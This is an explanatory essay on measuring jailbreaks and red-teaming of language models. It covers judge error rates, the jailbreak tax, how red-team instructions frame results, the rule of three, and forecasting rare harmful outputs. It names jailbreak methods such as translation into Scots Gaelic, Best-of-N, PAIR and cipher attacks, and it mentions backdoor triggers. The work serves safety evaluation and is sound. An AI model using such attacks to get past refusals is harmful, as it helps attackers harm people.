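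### Empty jailbreaks and mistaken judges

An attack can get past a refusal and still produce nothing useful. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for attacking GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. Most of the answers were vacuous or incoherent. One published example seemed to begin instructions for a bomb, but the full replies contained nothing anyone could act on.

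Their StrongREJECT judge is a language model that decides whether a reply refuses (1 if it does, 0 if not) and rates how specific and convincing it is, each on a scale that runs from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

StrongREJECT gives a score of 0.5 to a reply rated 0.25 for specificity and 0.75 for persuasiveness. The formula is imperfect, because a convincing reply with no specific content could also score 0.5. In a comparison of several judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies, searching for standard refusal phrases overestimated harmfulness by an average of 0.48 on the same scale, while StrongREJECT overestimated it by 0.01.

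The effect of a judge's mistakes on the measured success rate follows from a short formula:

expected measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

Here α is the true rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. In the shop's test, 3% of replies gave usable help. If t were 90% and f were 5%, the measured rate would be 7.6%, and nearly two thirds of the counted successes would be false. False positives inflate extraction rates in a similar way when a model guesses predictable text.

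If a judge's errors differ between models, they can create a gap in measured success rates where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues work through an example in which two models have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge flags one model's replies more readily, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. They also cite a real case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. In tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, a rule-based judge scored an attack at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge scored it at 64% and 36%.

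Recent studies disagree about how accurate the judges are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four open-weight models under several attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four judges did little better than chance on average. Combining them did not fix this, because they sometimes gave the same wrong answer. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges and got much better results. The best, JADES, breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each one. It matched human judgments on 92% of the replies in one dataset and 95% in another.

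The choice of replies probably explains much of the disagreement. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only replies that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the obvious refusals and left many harmless replies that the judge had misclassified. Mu's datasets were not filtered this way, although one of them also left out refusals. On that dataset, the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark was 85.5% accurate overall, but about 35% of the successes it reported were false.

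Replies that are hard to judge matter most when an attack makes many attempts, because a single false alarm, a harmless reply flagged as harmful, can count as a success. More attempts raise the chance of a false alarm as well as the chance of a real jailbreak. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward. In the original Best-of-N study, researchers checked successes by hand to guard against this problem. Collecting several flagged replies to each request, instead of stopping at the first, is a precaution that takes less work.

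### Whether jailbroken answers are worse

Some answers are empty because the attack stops the model from refusing but also makes it less capable. Souly and colleagues tested this by applying 37 jailbreaks to a model with no refusal training, and to GPT-4o as it answered harmless exam questions. The jailbreaks that best bypassed refusals tended to lower answer quality.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy models lose when they are jailbroken. They trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects such as mathematics, where they could mark the answers. Every jailbreak they tried got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92%.

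Jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in stronger models. In an Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed maximum reasoning. Most of the jailbreaks used ciphers, which weaker models often failed to decode. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack on classifiers.

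Jailbreaks also reduced performance more on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on questions that tested recall. In a preliminary experiment with an agent, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals fell 40% on average under some of the jailbreaks. A jailbroken model may therefore answer an attacker's factual questions almost as well as usual, but could do much worse on a long task. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on any such loss when they argue that a model is safe.

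### How instructions shape what a red team finds

A red team's results also depend on what it was told to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Some instructions were little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others described a single kind of harm in hundreds of words.

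The researchers then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises for three subjects (harm to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. A language model followed each version to write 100 attacks, revised them with the PAIR method, and tried them on five open-weight models. Another model judged the replies.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
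|---|---|
| With examples of attacks | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

These differences are suggestive at best. Whether the instructions had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals they came from, so something else about those originals could explain the differences. The evidence on subject and detail is stronger because the researchers varied both deliberately. Against GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general and 5.3% when they named a specific, severe example. For psychological harm, the most detailed instructions had the highest average success rate across the five models.

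Changing the subject shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). The experiment used language models as attackers, and people might respond differently to the same wording. Whatever the exact figures, if the shop tells its red team to look for offensive language, a clean result is no evidence that the assistant protects customers' addresses.

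### What zero successes mean

Even a well-designed test can miss a failure because it is rare. The formula for repeated jailbreak attempts also gives the largest failure rate, p, that is still reasonably consistent with no failures in n independent trials. At that rate, a clean result has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if a model has no failures in 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. To lower that limit to one in a million, a red team would need about three million trials without a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even at that rate, a service handling a million queries a day would produce about one harmful reply daily.

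The rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the inputs the model will later receive. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing inputs that are likely to make the model fail. Suppose a model always fails on one type of prompt, which makes up one in every thousand prompts, and never fails on the rest. A random test of 300 prompts has a 74% chance of missing the problem. The rule's limit of 1% would still be correct for random prompts, but an attacker who finds the bad type can succeed every time. Adaptive attacks search for such prompts, and the trigger of an undetectable backdoor might never appear in a random sample.

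Small changes of wording can affect the chance of a harmful answer even without an attacker. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 rewordings of each harmful request, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

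### Forecasting rare failures

A reply either fails or does not, but the probability of failure is a number that researchers can measure even when it is tiny. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to predict the worst request in a large set from a small one. They converted each request's failure probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

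Among the riskiest requests, the highest score should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a failure probability of 0.01% and the riskiest of 1,000 has 0.1%. The straight line then predicts about 0.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 and 2% for the riskiest of 100,000, so a developer could foresee a serious problem before seeing any harmful reply.

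When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer, and the models they tested are now old. Like the rule of three, their forecasts also assume that later requests will come from the same source as the test requests. They acknowledge that real attackers may adapt, which would make this assumption false.

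Angell and colleagues made the individual probabilities cheaper to estimate. They altered a model's activations so that it gave harmful replies more often, sampled from this unsafe version and corrected for the change:

estimated probability = (1/k) × Σᵢ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of replies, P and Q are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models give to reply xᵢ, and h is 1 if the judge labels the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. If 50 of 500 replies are harmful and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model than under the unsafe one, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, but it needs access to the weights.

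These small probabilities matter when a request is repeated many times. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 plain requests when the researchers took its single most likely reply. When they sampled 10,000 random replies to each request, it answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once. Some of this increase may be false, because the researchers judged harm with a version of StrongREJECT that was also used to select replies for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where people found many of the replies it flagged to be harmless.

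### From a vulnerability to a harm

A successful attack shows that a model has a vulnerability. To estimate the harm, a red team also needs to know what the attacker gains over other sources of help and how much skill and time the attack takes. For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues chose questions that anyone with internet access could answer within an hour, so that the replies would be safe to publish. A jailbreak that works on all of them proves that refusals can fail, but it would save a criminal at most an hour of research per question.

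*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which red-teams models for developers, tries to measure this gain. Graders first score the user's request without seeing the reply, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. Someone who receives an explanation must still write the code and find a target, while someone who receives working code only has to find a target. The same scanning tool is a medium-level finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a victim.

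Scale's method also counts a needless refusal as a failure. Most people who ask a model for security help are developers, students or defenders, and they need many of the same tools as attackers.

In September 2026, the company tested six models on 1,849 handwritten prompts about cyber misuse. The most permissive, an open-weight model, gave harmful, usable replies to 44% of them. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. These figures come from a simpler test in which a language model judged whether each reply was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. They do not measure needless refusals or how much the replies would help an attacker.

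Oathout and colleagues point out that an attacker refused by a closed model can turn to a more permissive one. This reduces the added harm from jailbreaking the closed model, but only for tasks the more permissive model can do equally well. A direct test would give one group the jailbroken model and another group only the alternatives, then compare how much of the task each group completed and how long it took.

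### Reassurance and information

Critics argue that red teaming can make people feel safer without revealing much about the risk. Feffer and others asked in the title of a 2024 review whether it was a silver bullet or "security theater", and found that it lacked structure and common standards. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Friedler and colleagues, who studied the 2023 DEF CON exercise and argued that red teaming cannot adequately assess the harms that arise once people use AI in society. For example, a weekend of testing prompts will not show what happens when a hospital or a court relies on the system for a year. The developer also often chooses the testers, the subject and the time allowed, and can then report that experts found nothing serious.

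Defenders of red teaming reply that this criticism expects it to do something it was not designed for. Anthropic has described red teaming as a qualitative method that can come before automated, quantitative tests. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise exempt exercises that aim only to find examples of failure. A single working attack is worth knowing about even if nobody knows how common such attacks are. Developers can often act on it, as OpenAI and Google did after FAR.AI's tests of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

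This is a good defence of red teaming as a way to find faults, but anyone who makes it concedes the critics' main point about using a clean result as evidence of safety. A statement that "extensive red teaming found no serious problems" gives a reader almost nothing to check. A more useful statement would be that ten specialists each spent 40 hours trying to make the shop's assistant reveal customers' addresses, that they had access to its system prompt, and that two people read every reply. A reader could then see that nobody had tested whether the assistant would approve a fraudulent refund.
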